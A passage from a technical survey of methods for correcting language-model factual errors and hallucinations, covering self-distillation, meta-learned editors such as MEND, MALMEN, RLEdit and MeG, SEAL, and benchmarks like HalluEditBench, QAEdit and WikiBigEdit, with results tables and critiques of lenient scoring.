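Another test, which taught a model new facts, is closer to correcting hallucinations. It used Wikipedia articles about nine natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about them for training. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

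| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Further pre-training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Right article always in the context | 91% | 100% |

The model trained with SDFT came close to one with perfect retrieval, even though it answered without the articles. Like the question about a Monday visit, the indirect questions test consequences. But the model learned about all the disasters together, so this experiment doesn't test whether it would retain one correction after learning the next. Shenfeld and colleagues report general-test scores only for the skills, so it is unclear how learning about the disasters affected the model's other knowledge.

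SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes about four times as long, because the student generates new answers throughout training. Its results depend on how well the model uses its context. On the chemistry questions, SDFT scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, but 4 points higher with a 7-billion-weight model and 7 points higher with a 14-billion-weight model. Students can also pick up the teacher's phrasing, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when they haven't been given a text. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the training mostly prevents this.

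### Why SFT won in the twenty-fact study

O'Neill and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their twenty-fact study. Accuracy on earlier facts was 46% after SFT on varied examples and 27 to 31% after on-policy distillation. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

The context given to the teacher may matter most. O'Neill and colleagues gave their teacher one sentence stating the fact. In the disasters test, Shenfeld and colleagues gave theirs the article and a worked answer to the question. When they removed the worked answer, accuracy fell from 89% to 75%, below the 80% for SFT.

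SFT also had better training data than distillation in the twenty-fact study. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, wrote 24 SFT examples for each fact, including answers that worked through the fact's consequences. Distillation used the prompts from those examples but not the answers, so the student could learn only what a 4-billion-parameter teacher could work out from one sentence. In the disasters test, by contrast, SDFT and SFT used the same questions and answers.

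The teacher may have become worse as training went on. For each new fact, O'Neill and colleagues used the current model as the teacher, so any damage from earlier facts carried over. Their SFT models became worse at using facts in the prompt over the twenty rounds. If the distilled models did too, each teacher would have been a little less reliable than the one before. The disasters came in a single round of training, which gave such damage less chance to build up.

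The facts were harder to teach by distillation because most of them contradicted what the model had already learned, whereas the 2025 disasters were new to it. A teacher can revert to what it learned earlier partway through an answer, and the student then learns the mistake. The model's small size may have contributed too, since SDFT also did worse than SFT on a model with 3 billion weights. But Qwen3-4B is a newer model, and with the fact in its prompt it initially answered 91% of questions correctly under lenient grading, so poor use of context is unlikely to be the main problem.

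On-policy distillation may also have taught each fact less well in the first place, since the final scores don't separate learning from forgetting.

On-policy training beat training on answers written in advance by the same kind of teacher, both in the twenty-fact study, by 14 to 18 points, and on Shenfeld and colleagues' tool-use task. Whether on-policy training beats SFT seems to depend on the SFT examples, as the digit experiment would suggest. A fairer test on the twenty facts would put Claude's worked answers in the teacher's context and measure accuracy on each fact right after training on it and again at the end.

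## Training a model to take corrections (meta-learning)

People designed almost all the update rules described so far. Meta-learning trains the update rule on thousands of practice corrections so that later corrections work better. The training takes a lot of computation, but the finished rule can correct a fact in a fraction of a second. Its main weakness in continual use is that every correction changes the model that the rule was trained to correct.

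The training has two nested loops. An inner step makes one practice correction, and an outer loop improves the rule according to how the corrected model behaves. One round works like this:

1. The program takes a practice correction, such as a museum's new closing day, and the current rule turns it into a change to the model's weights.
2. The corrected model answers a reworded version of the question and an unrelated question.
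3. The program adjusts the rule so that the same correction would have given a better answer to the reworded question and changed the unrelated answer less.
4. The program undoes the practice correction and moves on to another.

Let φ be the numbers that define the rule, and let θ′ = U_φ(θ, c) be the model's weights after the rule has applied correction c to the original weights θ. Training looks for the φ that minimises the average, over many practice corrections, of

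−log p_θ′(y′ | x′) + λ · KL(p_θ(· | z) ‖ p_θ′(· | z)).

Here x′ is the reworded question, y′ is its right answer and z is the unrelated question. The first term is the edit loss, which falls when the correction carries over to new wording. The second measures how much unrelated answers change, and λ sets its weight. This objective directly trains for carrying corrections over to new wording and keeping unrelated answers stable, whereas fine-tuning on a single correction only rewards the model for reproducing that correction.

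### Turning a gradient into a better edit

In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduce MEND, a set of small networks that take the gradient ordinary fine-tuning would use and turn it into a more precise change. The gradient's size makes this difficult. One feed-forward table in Llama 3 8B has about 59 million weights, and its gradient has as many numbers. A network that took them all as input and produced the same number as output would be far larger than the model itself.

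MEND avoids this because the gradient for one token is δuᵀ, where u is the list of 14,336 numbers that enter the layer and δ is a list of 4,096 numbers describing how the loss depends on the layer's output. Each entry in the gradient is one number from u times one number from δ, so MEND's network needs only these 18,432 numbers. It produces two new lists, ũ and δ̃, and the edit subtracts α δ̃ũᵀ from the weights, where α is a step size also learned in training. For longer texts, MEND adds up the changes for all the tokens.

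The two-number memory used earlier shows how changing these lists can help. The gallery's key was (0.6, 0.8), and correcting the gallery's output in that direction damaged the Lindholm's output. An editor that replaced the key with (0, 1.25) would make the same correction without affecting the Lindholm. But MEND's network receives only the new correction, not the earlier ones, so it can learn which directions usually matter to other answers, but not that the Lindholm in particular needs protection.

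On GPT-J, 88% of MEND's edits succeeded, compared with 80% for fine-tuning, and MEND worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text only about a quarter as much as fine-tuning did. These edits changed how the model continued a passage, so the results are little evidence about correcting facts. On factual questions, MEND scored 89% with a model of 11 billion weights, barely above fine-tuning's 87%.

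A trained editor is also fast. Meng and colleagues report that MEND made 10,000 updates to GPT-J in 98 seconds, while ROME took 12.3 hours. The 98 seconds don't include training the editor, which Mitchell and colleagues say takes less than a day on one GPU.

MEND's edits can still spread too far. After Mitchell and colleagues corrected a small model's answer about who was president of Mexico, the model named the same man, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, as vice president. Edits can also fail to reach facts that follow from the correction. *PropMEND* (2025) points out that MEND's outer loop only rewards right answers to paraphrases, so the editor isn't specifically trained to make the model say that visitors can now enter the Lindholm on Mondays.

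### Combining thousands of edits

MEND handles several corrections at once by computing a change for each and adding the changes together. In tests on a small model, edit success fell from 98% for one correction to 89% for 25 and 67% for 125.

Adding the changes fails when keys overlap. Suppose the outputs for the Lindholm, with key (1, 0), and a second museum, with key (0.6, 0.8), should both rise by 1. The changes that correct each museum separately are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), but their sum, (1.6, 0.8), raises both outputs by 1.6. The change (1, 0.5) raises both by exactly 1.

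Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, find such a change by least squares. Their editor, MALMEN, keeps MEND's network but uses its output only to work out how much each key's value should change. It then computes a single weight change,

S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + ρI)⁻¹,

where U contains the keys side by side and D contains the desired changes. This resembles MEMIT's closed-form solution, but with a small term, ρI, in place of MEMIT's summary of preserved facts. MALMEN relies on the outer loop to teach the network which changes leave other answers alone. With 512 facts and a small GPT-2 model, least squares raised edit success from 52% to 99.7%.

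MALMEN edited 16,384 facts in GPT-J in 12.25 hours, including training the editor, while MEMIT took 33.75 hours. In a test with 8,192 facts, the model correctly answered 99.7% of the edited questions and 92.8% of the reworded ones. It still failed on reversed questions, so teaching it the capital of France did not enable it to name the country whose capital is Paris, although Tan and colleagues' definition counts such questions as equivalent.

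All these facts went into the model in a single update, so the result shows that a learned editor can handle a large batch, but not what happens when another batch is added later.

### An editor for a model that keeps changing

The two lists that MEND and MALMEN work from depend on the model's current weights. The editor is trained only on lists from the original model. After many edits, the same museum question produces different lists, and the editor may turn them into a poor weight change. That change moves the weights further from the original ones, so the next change may be worse still. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) says that MEND gradually deteriorates in this way until it can no longer edit.

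Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, put the limit for such editors at around 100 edits. In their main test, they edited 8,000 ZsRE facts in 400 batches of 20. After all the edits, Llama 3 8B answered none of the edited questions correctly with MEND and 9.9% with MALMEN. MALMEN reached 94.6% with Gemma 2 on a fact-checking dataset, so the collapse depends on the model and the task.

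Li and colleagues retrained the editor after every three batches to keep up with changes in the model, but on Llama 3 8B with ZsRE, MEND still scored zero and MALMEN reached only 12.2%. Retraining adapts the editor to the new weights but doesn't restore facts the model has already lost. The training objective doesn't protect earlier corrections either, since the unrelated questions it uses will rarely include them.

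Li and colleagues' method, RLEdit, trains the editor on whole sequences of corrections. The editor makes one change, then works out the next from the changed model, and so on. Li and colleagues treat this as reinforcement learning, in which the editor is the agent, each weight change is an action, and the reward after step t is

−(edit loss + λ · change on unrelated questions + loss on recent edits + η‖Δ_t‖²).

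The third term repeats the first two for the ten previous steps, counting older steps less. The last term penalises large changes to the model's weights, Δ_t. RLEdit measures the change on unrelated questions against the original model, so small shifts can't build up undetected. The program adjusts the editor only at the end of the sequence, to maximise the total reward.

Sequence training exposes the editor to weights that change as they will in use. Without it, edit success on Llama 3 8B after 2,000 ZsRE edits fell from 88.7% to 0.6%. Removing the term for recent edits lowered edit success by only 0.03 points and accuracy on reworded questions by 2.7 points. Practising on changed weights therefore seems much more important than explicitly rehearsing old corrections, at least across 20 weight changes.

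RLEdit also needs the running rescaling that Ma and colleagues tested, without which it collapsed.

### How far RLEdit's tests reach

The next table shows edit success on Llama 3 8B for ZsRE facts edited in batches of 100. Li and colleagues tested all the facts after the last batch. *UltraEdit* (2025), which describes another editing method, does the same because scores taken after each batch would not reflect the final model.

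| Facts edited | Weight changes | AlphaEdit | RLEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 94.5% | 88.7% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 93.8% | 85.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| 15,000 | 150 | 84.4% | 87.8% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 77.7% | 91.4% |

AlphaEdit, which has no trained editor, did better than RLEdit up to 10,000 facts and worse after that. The comparison is only approximate, because Li and colleagues used one version of ZsRE for the closed-form editors and another for the learned ones. AlphaEdit's scores also vary a lot between studies. After 5,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, Li and colleagues report 94.7%, while Suresh and Hariharan report 49.0%.

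RLEdit did less well on CounterFact. After 10,000 edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 80.7% of the edited questions but only 62.3% of the reworded ones. The second figure is not far above chance, so many corrections probably worked only for the wording used in the edit.

The 20,000 facts also required only 200 weight changes. Li and colleagues tested up to 1,000 changes of five facts each and report good results, but they warn that training the editor becomes unstable and often fails when edits are very frequent. This may explain why RLEdit failed when Liu and colleagues made edits one at a time. The evidence so far supports using RLEdit for batches of corrections, but not for changing the weights after each complaint.

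### Generating new weights for each question

Another way to cope with changing weights is to leave the model's existing weights fixed. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025) introduced MeG, which adds a single neuron to one layer and generates new weights for that neuron with each question.

To prepare MeG, the developer uses ordinary training to find, for each correction, neuron weights that make the model give the new answer. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, then learns to produce those weights from the question. Unlike the meta-learning described above, this method has no outer loop that tests the corrected model.

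For each question, a second network is used to detect whether it concerns a stored correction. Wan and colleagues trained this network to sort the corrected questions into ten categories assigned at random. After training, it gives one category a high probability when a question resembles those it memorised, but not for other questions. If no category gets a high probability, MeG sets the neuron's weights to zero and the original model answers. With Phi-2, a small model, generating the weights took about 0.03 seconds, or 6% of the answering time.

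The following results are for Llama 3 8B after 10,000 corrections made together. The model wrote each answer without help, and the "unrelated" columns show how many answers stayed the same.

| Method | ZsRE: edited | ZsRE: reworded | ZsRE: unrelated | CounterFact: edited | CounterFact: reworded | CounterFact: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 75.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 86.5% | 39.3% | 9.6% |
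| MALMEN | 87.2% | 58.0% | 44.7% | 92.3% | 28.8% | 3.4% |
| MeG | 98.9% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 98.5% | 46.1% | 61.0% |

MALMEN left only 3.4% of the unrelated CounterFact answers unchanged. Older tests can miss this kind of damage. Wan and colleagues note that earlier studies usually measured accuracy on unrelated questions, which was below 30% and did not fall when one wrong answer replaced another. Many tests also supply the correct start of the answer, which raises MALMEN's score on unrelated ZsRE questions from 44.7% to 85.9%.

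MeG did better on every measure, though Wan and colleagues were testing their own method. Phi-2's score on a mathematics test rose from 42.8% to 61.2% after 10,000 factual edits, which looks odd because MeG should not affect answers to mathematics questions. The tests before and after the edits may have used different settings.

MeG's weak point is reworded questions. Its accuracy on them fell from 81.4% with 1,024 ZsRE corrections to 61.3% with 10,000. Making the second network accept less familiar questions helps a little, but also lets more unrelated ones through. MeG could also lose earlier corrections if the developer trained the generator only on new ones. Wan and colleagues tested corrections made together, so they did not measure this.

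### Learning which words matter

The editors above need someone to write each correction as a question and answer. A developer may instead have a stream of documents, such as museum notices, and not know what visitors will ask about them. *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models* (Hu, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning on such a stream hardly improved a model's answers to questions about the documents.

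Researchers suspect that training gives too much weight to the wrong words. In the text "The UK Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak. Reports suggest", an older model might already find "Rishi" fairly likely, because Sunak was well known before taking office. "Reports" has a low probability because almost any word can start a sentence. The usual loss therefore changes the model more to predict "Reports", which contains no useful information.

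Their method, CaMeLS, uses a small language model to give each token a weight, w_i. The inner step trains the main model on

−Σ w_i log p(token i | tokens before it).

The outer loop then tests the updated model on questions about the document and adjusts the weighting model to improve the answers. It also penalises changes in the main model's predictions on ordinary text. In a notice about the Lindholm, the weighting model should learn to give "Tuesdays" a high weight and the greeting very little.

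CaMeLS included an early way to handle changing weights. During training, the main model learns from six documents in a row and then answers questions about all six, so a weighting that let the sixth document erase the first would score badly. The main model keeps its changed weights from one round to the next and is reset to the original after every four rounds, so the weighting model is trained on models up to 24 updates away from the original. Hu and colleagues tested CaMeLS on streams of 1,170 to 3,001 texts and report that the main model learned substantially more than with ordinary fine-tuning or two simple rules for picking out important words.

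The weighting model can also update models it wasn't trained with. Hu and colleagues trained it with a small version of GPT-2, then used it unchanged to update GPT-J. MEND's network depends on the sizes and internal signals of a particular model, so a developer who switches models would need to train a new one. CaMeLS adds little time to each update, taking 782 milliseconds per document on a larger GPT-2 model, compared with 773 for ordinary fine-tuning.

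*Online Adaptation of Language Models with a Memory of Amortized Contexts* (2024) addresses the same task without changing the language model. One trained network compresses each document into a set of numbers, which is saved. When a question arrives, another network combines the saved sets into one adjustment that steers the model's answer. New documents can't overwrite old ones in this memory. But the method has to find the right information for each question, as retrieval does, and compressing a notice might lose a crucial word.

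### Models that write their own training data

O'Neill and colleagues found that models retained facts much better when later training used varied examples, but a stronger model had to write those examples. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, which trains a model to write its own examples. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", here a list of statements that follow from the text. From the Lindholm's notice, it might write that the museum is closed on Tuesdays and that visitors can come on Mondays.

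In the inner loop, the program trains a LoRA adapter on this text, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop uses reinforcement learning. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits, and the program trains and tests a separate copy of the model on each. The program keeps the self-edit that led to the best answers for each passage, then trains the model to write self-edits more like the 50 it kept. Zweiger and colleagues ran two such rounds with Qwen 2.5 7B.

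| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 on single passages is about seven of 974 questions, which is too small to matter. Its lead with 200 passages is larger. The passages come from SQuAD, an older set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The model could answer a third of the questions before training, so not all the material was new to it.

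A better prompt achieved as much as the reinforcement learning. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained model for a long list of statements, it scored 49.3% on single passages. Asking it to rewrite the passage in several ways gave 49.4%, and two rounds of reinforcement learning also raised that score to 55.6%. Across five prompts, training added between 2.5 and 11.4 points. A developer should therefore try different prompts first, because each round of SEAL requires 750 short fine-tuning runs and takes about six hours on two high-end GPUs.

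SEAL also forgets. Zweiger and colleagues had the model learn eight passages in turn and retested it on all the earlier ones after each update. Accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell, though the model did not collapse. This is unsurprising, because SEAL's reward depends only on questions about the new passage, not on unrelated answers or earlier corrections. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising self-edits that make earlier answers worse. That would make SEAL more like RLEdit, but every trial would need more tests.

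*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) builds on SEAL with Qwen3-8B and defines a self-edit more broadly, as any procedure a system can execute to change itself and do better at a task. A self-edit could collect data, train the weights or alter the program around the model. A system could then, in principle, learn when to train on the Lindholm's new hours and when just to save a note. However, the study limits self-edits to training data and training settings, as SEAL does.

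### Inserted facts instead of observed errors

Most of this evidence concerns facts that researchers chose to insert, not observed hallucinations. Many of the inserted facts are false. For example, one of Li and colleagues' CounterFact edits teaches the model that the Dutch soap opera *Goede Tijden, Slechte Tijden* is in Norwegian. For fact-checking, Mitchell and colleagues chose at random whether to insert "true" or "false". Tan and colleagues used correct answers for their larger models, but took the questions from a standard dataset. CaMeLS and SEAL learn from real articles, which may add knowledge without correcting any particular error.

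False targets make it easy to check that an edit took effect, but training on them also teaches the editor to insert whatever it receives. It would store a visitor's mistaken report about the Lindholm as readily as the museum's own notice, so Li and colleagues recommend strict validation. The tests mainly use short questions, so a high score doesn't show that the model makes fewer false claims when it writes freely.

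A developer could instead train an editor on a log of confirmed errors and add follow-up questions and pushback from insistent users to the outer loop. Collecting enough examples would be difficult. MALMEN's question-answering dataset has 244,173 training examples, and RLEdit used about 10,000 for CounterFact. At 100 confirmed corrections a week, collecting 10,000 would take almost two years, so a first editor would probably still have to learn mostly from inserted facts.

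## Tests of correction methods on real hallucinations

Tests of fact editing can also include many facts that the model already knows. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B on three standard test sets before editing it, and the model scored 47%, 37% and 61%. Editing with ROME then raised all three scores above 95%, but a good part of each score came from questions the model could already answer.

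### Two thousand errors per model

Huang and colleagues built HalluEditBench from errors that each model had actually made, so that it would measure only corrections. They took 143,557 facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, removed those with more than one listed answer, and questioned Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 about the rest. Each model got more than 12,000 answers wrong. The test uses about 2,000 of these errors per model, covering 26 topics in nine domains such as geography, health and business. Each model therefore scores 0% before any correction method is applied. An answer counts as wrong if it differs from Wikidata, so a few of the errors may be right answers that the database lacks.

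In one case, Llama 3 named the wrong hill as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago. The table shows how the five measures apply to that error, with some questions shortened.

| Measure | Example question | Successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | What is the country's highest point? | El Cerro del Aripo |
| Generalization | Which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point? | Trinidad and Tobago |
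| Portability | Which mountain range contains the highest point? | Northern Range |
| Locality | What is the capital? | Same as before editing |
| Robustness | You were wrong. Is it El Cerro del Aripo? | Yes |

The seven methods were ROME, MEMIT, GRACE, in-context editing, LoRA and two kinds of fine-tuning that change a single layer. GRACE corrected the most errors, followed in most cases by in-context editing, LoRA, ROME and MEMIT. The two kinds of single-layer fine-tuning came last. One of them, FT-M, trains on every token of the new answer. It had scored almost 100% on all three older test sets but corrected only about 60% of the errors in Llama 2 and Mistral.

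GRACE's corrections were narrow, and models edited with it did worse on every type of generalization question than they had before editing. This can happen because a model can get a fact wrong in one wording and right in another, and correcting the wrong answer can damage the right one. Only in-context editing improved results on these questions more than slightly.

Most methods also lowered accuracy on questions about the consequences of the fact, which Huang and colleagues tested with chains of two to six steps. Some of these chains barely test the correction. For example, Llama 3 said that someone called Vincenzo founded Fiat, but the founder was Giovanni Agnelli. The follow-up questions ask for the founder's nationality, the capital of that country and a famous ancient structure there. A model that still names Vincenzo could answer "Italian", "Rome" and "the Colosseum". This helps explain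 why unedited models scored above zero, but not why editing lowered their scores.

On Llama 3 and Mistral, every method except FT-M and in-context editing changed more than 60% of the answers to the locality questions. Other tests found far fewer changes. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported that a single ROME or MEMIT edit left 88 to 96% of unrelated answers unchanged, but its questions were about different subjects from the edit, such as a clock tower in London after an edit about a photographer's husband. HalluEditBench's questions are about the same subject as the edit, which is harder for methods that look up a fact by its subject. Some of its questions are also open-ended, such as what type of vehicles Fiat is known for, so a change of wording may have counted as a changed answer.

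In the robustness test, the user rejects the corrected answer up to ten times. On Llama 2, corrections by every method soon failed. On Llama 3 and Mistral, ROME and MEMIT corrections were stable, while GRACE and in-context editing corrections were fragile. The right reply is always "yes", so a model that tends to say yes would score well regardless of what it had learned. GRACE's low score may also have little to do with pressure, because each objection changes the wording of the prompt, and GRACE often fails to recognise new wordings.

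### How lenient scoring inflated the results

GRACE came first in HalluEditBench, but Yang and colleagues found that it corrected only 1.2% of Llama 2's errors. Their test set, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three public collections, and they tested each model only on questions it had initially got wrong. Six methods, each making one edit at a time to a fresh copy of Llama 2, corrected 38.5% of the errors on average. Under the scoring usual in editing research, their average success was about 96%.

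To find the cause, Yang and colleagues varied the scoring procedure on 3,000 questions with Llama 3 8B. The table shows their results, with each row including the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual procedure | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Short instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
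| Model writes without being fed the right words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| No credit for partly right answers | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Answer not cut to the right length | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

The first change only adds a line asking the model to answer the question, and labels for the question and answer, but it stopped most of GRACE's corrections from working. HalluEditBench repeats the question that exposed the error, which probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies.

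The second change removes teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct preceding words at every step. Suppose the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with "Juan". Under teacher forcing, the tester replaces "Juan" with "Horacio", and the model only has to continue with "Coppola". Nobody can do this for a real user, because it requires knowing the answer.

The last change causes the largest drop for most methods. The usual procedure cuts the output to the length of the right answer, which hides whatever follows. When allowed to continue, one edited model wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd", and another repeated the name of Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, was told to mark repeated answers as wrong, although a visitor who reads "Tuesdays Tuesdays Tuesdays" still learns when the Lindholm is closed. This row therefore measures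 damaged writing as well as false facts.

Lenient scoring also inflates the results of newer editors. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on Llama 3 8B with 1,000 ZsRE questions. Without teacher forcing, AlphaEdit's score fell from 96.2% to 78.0%, RLEdit's from 93.6% to 72.5% and UltraEdit's from 89.9% to 58.5%. The unedited model's score fell from 45.7% to 18.1%, so lenient scoring may also explain some of the knowledge that Llama 2 appeared to have on the older test sets.

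Gu and colleagues then gave the edited models multiple-choice questions that listed both the old answer and the new one. Models that wrote the new answer when asked directly often picked the old one in these questions. Gu and colleagues conclude that the edits had changed what the models write without replacing the stored facts. This would fit Holmov and colleagues' finding that zeroing one set of weights can undo many edits. But the same result could appear if editing makes models worse at multiple-choice questions in general.

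Developers can also check an edit with negated questions. If they have stored Tuesday as the Lindholm's new closing day, "Tuesday" is the wrong answer to "On which day is the Lindholm not closed?" *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edits this way and attributed most of the apparent gains from editing to shortcuts, in which the model gives the stored answer regardless of what the question means.

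Scoring can also make editing look more harmful than it is. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that before any editing, Llama 3 8B scored 35.7% by one measure on about half of one set of locality questions and 0% on the rest. A low locality score is evidence of damage only if the unedited model scored higher. Stricter scoring is becoming more common, at least for success rates. For example, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats answers written without teacher forcing as a core measure.

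### From one correction to half a million

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 corrections to each model, one after another. The average success rate across methods fell to about 9%, or under 3% excluding FT-M. FT-M still corrected 53% of the errors in Llama 2, 45% in Mistral and 23% in Llama 3, but left only 7%, 20% and 0.4% of unrelated answers unchanged, respectively.

Batching corrections didn't solve the problem. On Llama 3, MEMIT did best making all 1,000 corrections at once, and FT-M did best making them one at a time, but neither reached 30%. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make five batches of 20 corrections, the first batch worked well until later batches damaged it, and each new batch was less effective than the one before.

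FT-M's scores are weak evidence about fine-tuning in general and may understate how well it works. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes fine-tuning's poor results to how earlier studies implemented it. It recommends ordinary mini-batch training that passes through the whole set of corrections, repeated on the enlarged set whenever a new correction arrives. This form of replay makes fine-tuning competitive with specialised editors.

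*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much longer test, WikiBigEdit. Its 506,035 questions and answers, split into eight instalments, come from real changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. Not all of these changes correct errors or reflect new events. A change may just add an old fact, such as who taught Omar Khayyam, and the five models scored 41 to 50% before any updates.

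ROME and MEMIT broke Llama 2 within about 250 of these edits. WISE performed about as well as retrieval for the first few hundred, but after 10,000 the model did no better than it had unedited. When MEMIT made all 10,000 edits at once, the model did not collapse, but it scored lower than the unedited model. Meng and colleagues had reported 96.7% success for the same number of simultaneous edits on ZsRE.

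Across all eight instalments, simple LoRA training matched or beat the specialised editing methods, and retrieval did far better than either. The table gives the simpler methods' scores, averaged over five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Updated facts | Reworded questions | Two-step questions | Related facts that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45% | 43% | 40% | 45% |
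| Retrieval | 97% | 84% | 49% | 54% |
| Continual LoRA training | 53% | 47% | 37% | 38% |
| LoRA training with merging | 63% | 58% | 47% | 56% |

Retrieval did best by a wide margin, but took up to twice the computing time per question. Its 97% score overstates how well it works, because the store contained the very questions in the test. The reworded questions are more informative, and on those, accuracy on older facts fell with each instalment. This was a form of forgetting, even though every note was still in the store, because retrieval increasingly returned similar notes instead of the right one. When an answer depended on two updated facts, retrieval found both in only 10% of cases, and even then the models often failed to combine them.

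Continual LoRA training worked well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, but performance then declined until the models did no better than at the start, and sometimes worse. Thede and colleagues prevented most of this decline by merging the newly trained weights with the earlier ones, in a ratio of one to three, after each instalment of updates. The merged models learned less at first but overtook the unmerged ones after about 100,000 updates, and later training sometimes improved their answers about earlier facts. Smaller steps seem to have helped over a long stream of updates, though a score of 63% means that many updates were still not learned.

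### When the error is a habit

Some hallucinations have no single right answer to store. Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under one of the invented names. Stopping a model from recommending one invented name would do little good if it then made up another.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, tried to correct the tendency itself in three open models. They collected requests for Python packages that made a model invent names in more than half of its answers. Their method, BOUND, used 50 of these requests at a time for training and kept the rest for testing. It first finds the five weight matrices that most affect whether the model prefers invented names to real ones, then trains small LoRA additions to those matrices. The training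 minimises

L_real + 0.15 · L_invented + 0.03 · L_locality.

L_real is the ordinary loss for reproducing the real package names. L_invented averages −log(1 − p) over the invented names, where p is the length-adjusted probability of a name, so this loss falls as those names become less likely. L_locality is a KL penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on requests outside the training set.

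| Method | Answers with an invented name | Share of names that were invented | Answers with a real package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 83.7% | 43.0% | 81.8% |
| BOUND | 40.3% | 19.6% | 83.5% |
| MEMIT | 73.9% | 38.7% | 83.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.9% | 35.5% | 82.7% |
| DINM (designed to reduce toxic text) | 3.9% | 5.9% | 25.9% |
| ROME | 15.9% | 43.3% | 1.5% |

After editing with ROME, the model almost stopped recommending real packages, and 43% of the few names it still gave were invented, the same share as before, so ROME's excellent result in the first column is misleading. Full fine-tuning failed in a similar way. When Liu and colleagues asked the fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 for installation commands instead of a list, it named no packages. BOUND avoids this mainly through its L_real term. Without that term, the share of answers with a real package fell from 82% to 15% across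 the three models.

BOUND's training carried over to new requests. Across the models, it reduced the share of names that were invented from 45% to 9% on the training requests and from 44% to 15% on the new ones. It helped less on other tasks, reducing errors by a relative 34% for installation commands and 13% for packages used in generated code. Training on fifty examples therefore reduced errors that nobody had reported, which storing one fact at a time can't be expected to do. But Liu and colleagues trained each model in a single round, so their results don't show whether the improvement would survive a second round on a different kind of error.

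A package counts as "real" if it exists, even though it may be useless for the task. Because a public register lists every package, a program could remove unlisted names without changing the model, at least until an attacker registers one of those names. Having the model try again works less well. Liu and colleagues tested a system that checked each name and asked for a new answer up to five times, and about 60% of the final answers still contained an invented name.

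### Old models and newer ones

HalluEditBench, QAEdit and WikiBigEdit all use small open models from 2023 and 2024. The package study also includes Qwen3-8B, from 2025. BOUND cut the share of new requests for which this model invented a package name from 90% to 16%, but the model also named real packages slightly less often afterwards.

The criticisms of lenient scoring should hold for newer models, because giving any model part of the right answer makes the test easier. The results on user objections are the least likely to hold, since they already differed sharply between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Retrieval and in-context editing should work better in models that use their context better. Weight editing depends on the update rule as well as the model. The batch-equivalent update did well on Qwen3-8B, but those tests used inserted facts, and HalluEditBench came out too early to include this update.

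Current models still hallucinate, including about things they have just read. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested a dozen frontier and open models in grid worlds, chess games and computer terminals, where a program tracks the true state at every moment. The frontier models made almost no mistakes about what was directly in front of them but still made errors about what they had seen earlier. The models also relied more on statements they found in the environment than on their own observations. If they treat stored corrections the same way, they would be more likely to follow a note about the Lindholm's hours, even if the note were wrong.

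## How often to update the weights, given the cost of testing

A developer can correct the Lindholm museum's closing day in two steps. As soon as the museum confirms the change, they save a note outside the weights, which the model reads when a visitor asks. Every few weeks or months, they train the model on all the corrections that have built up, test it and release it. This lets visitors get the correct day before the next round of training, without the developer having to train on each fact separately.

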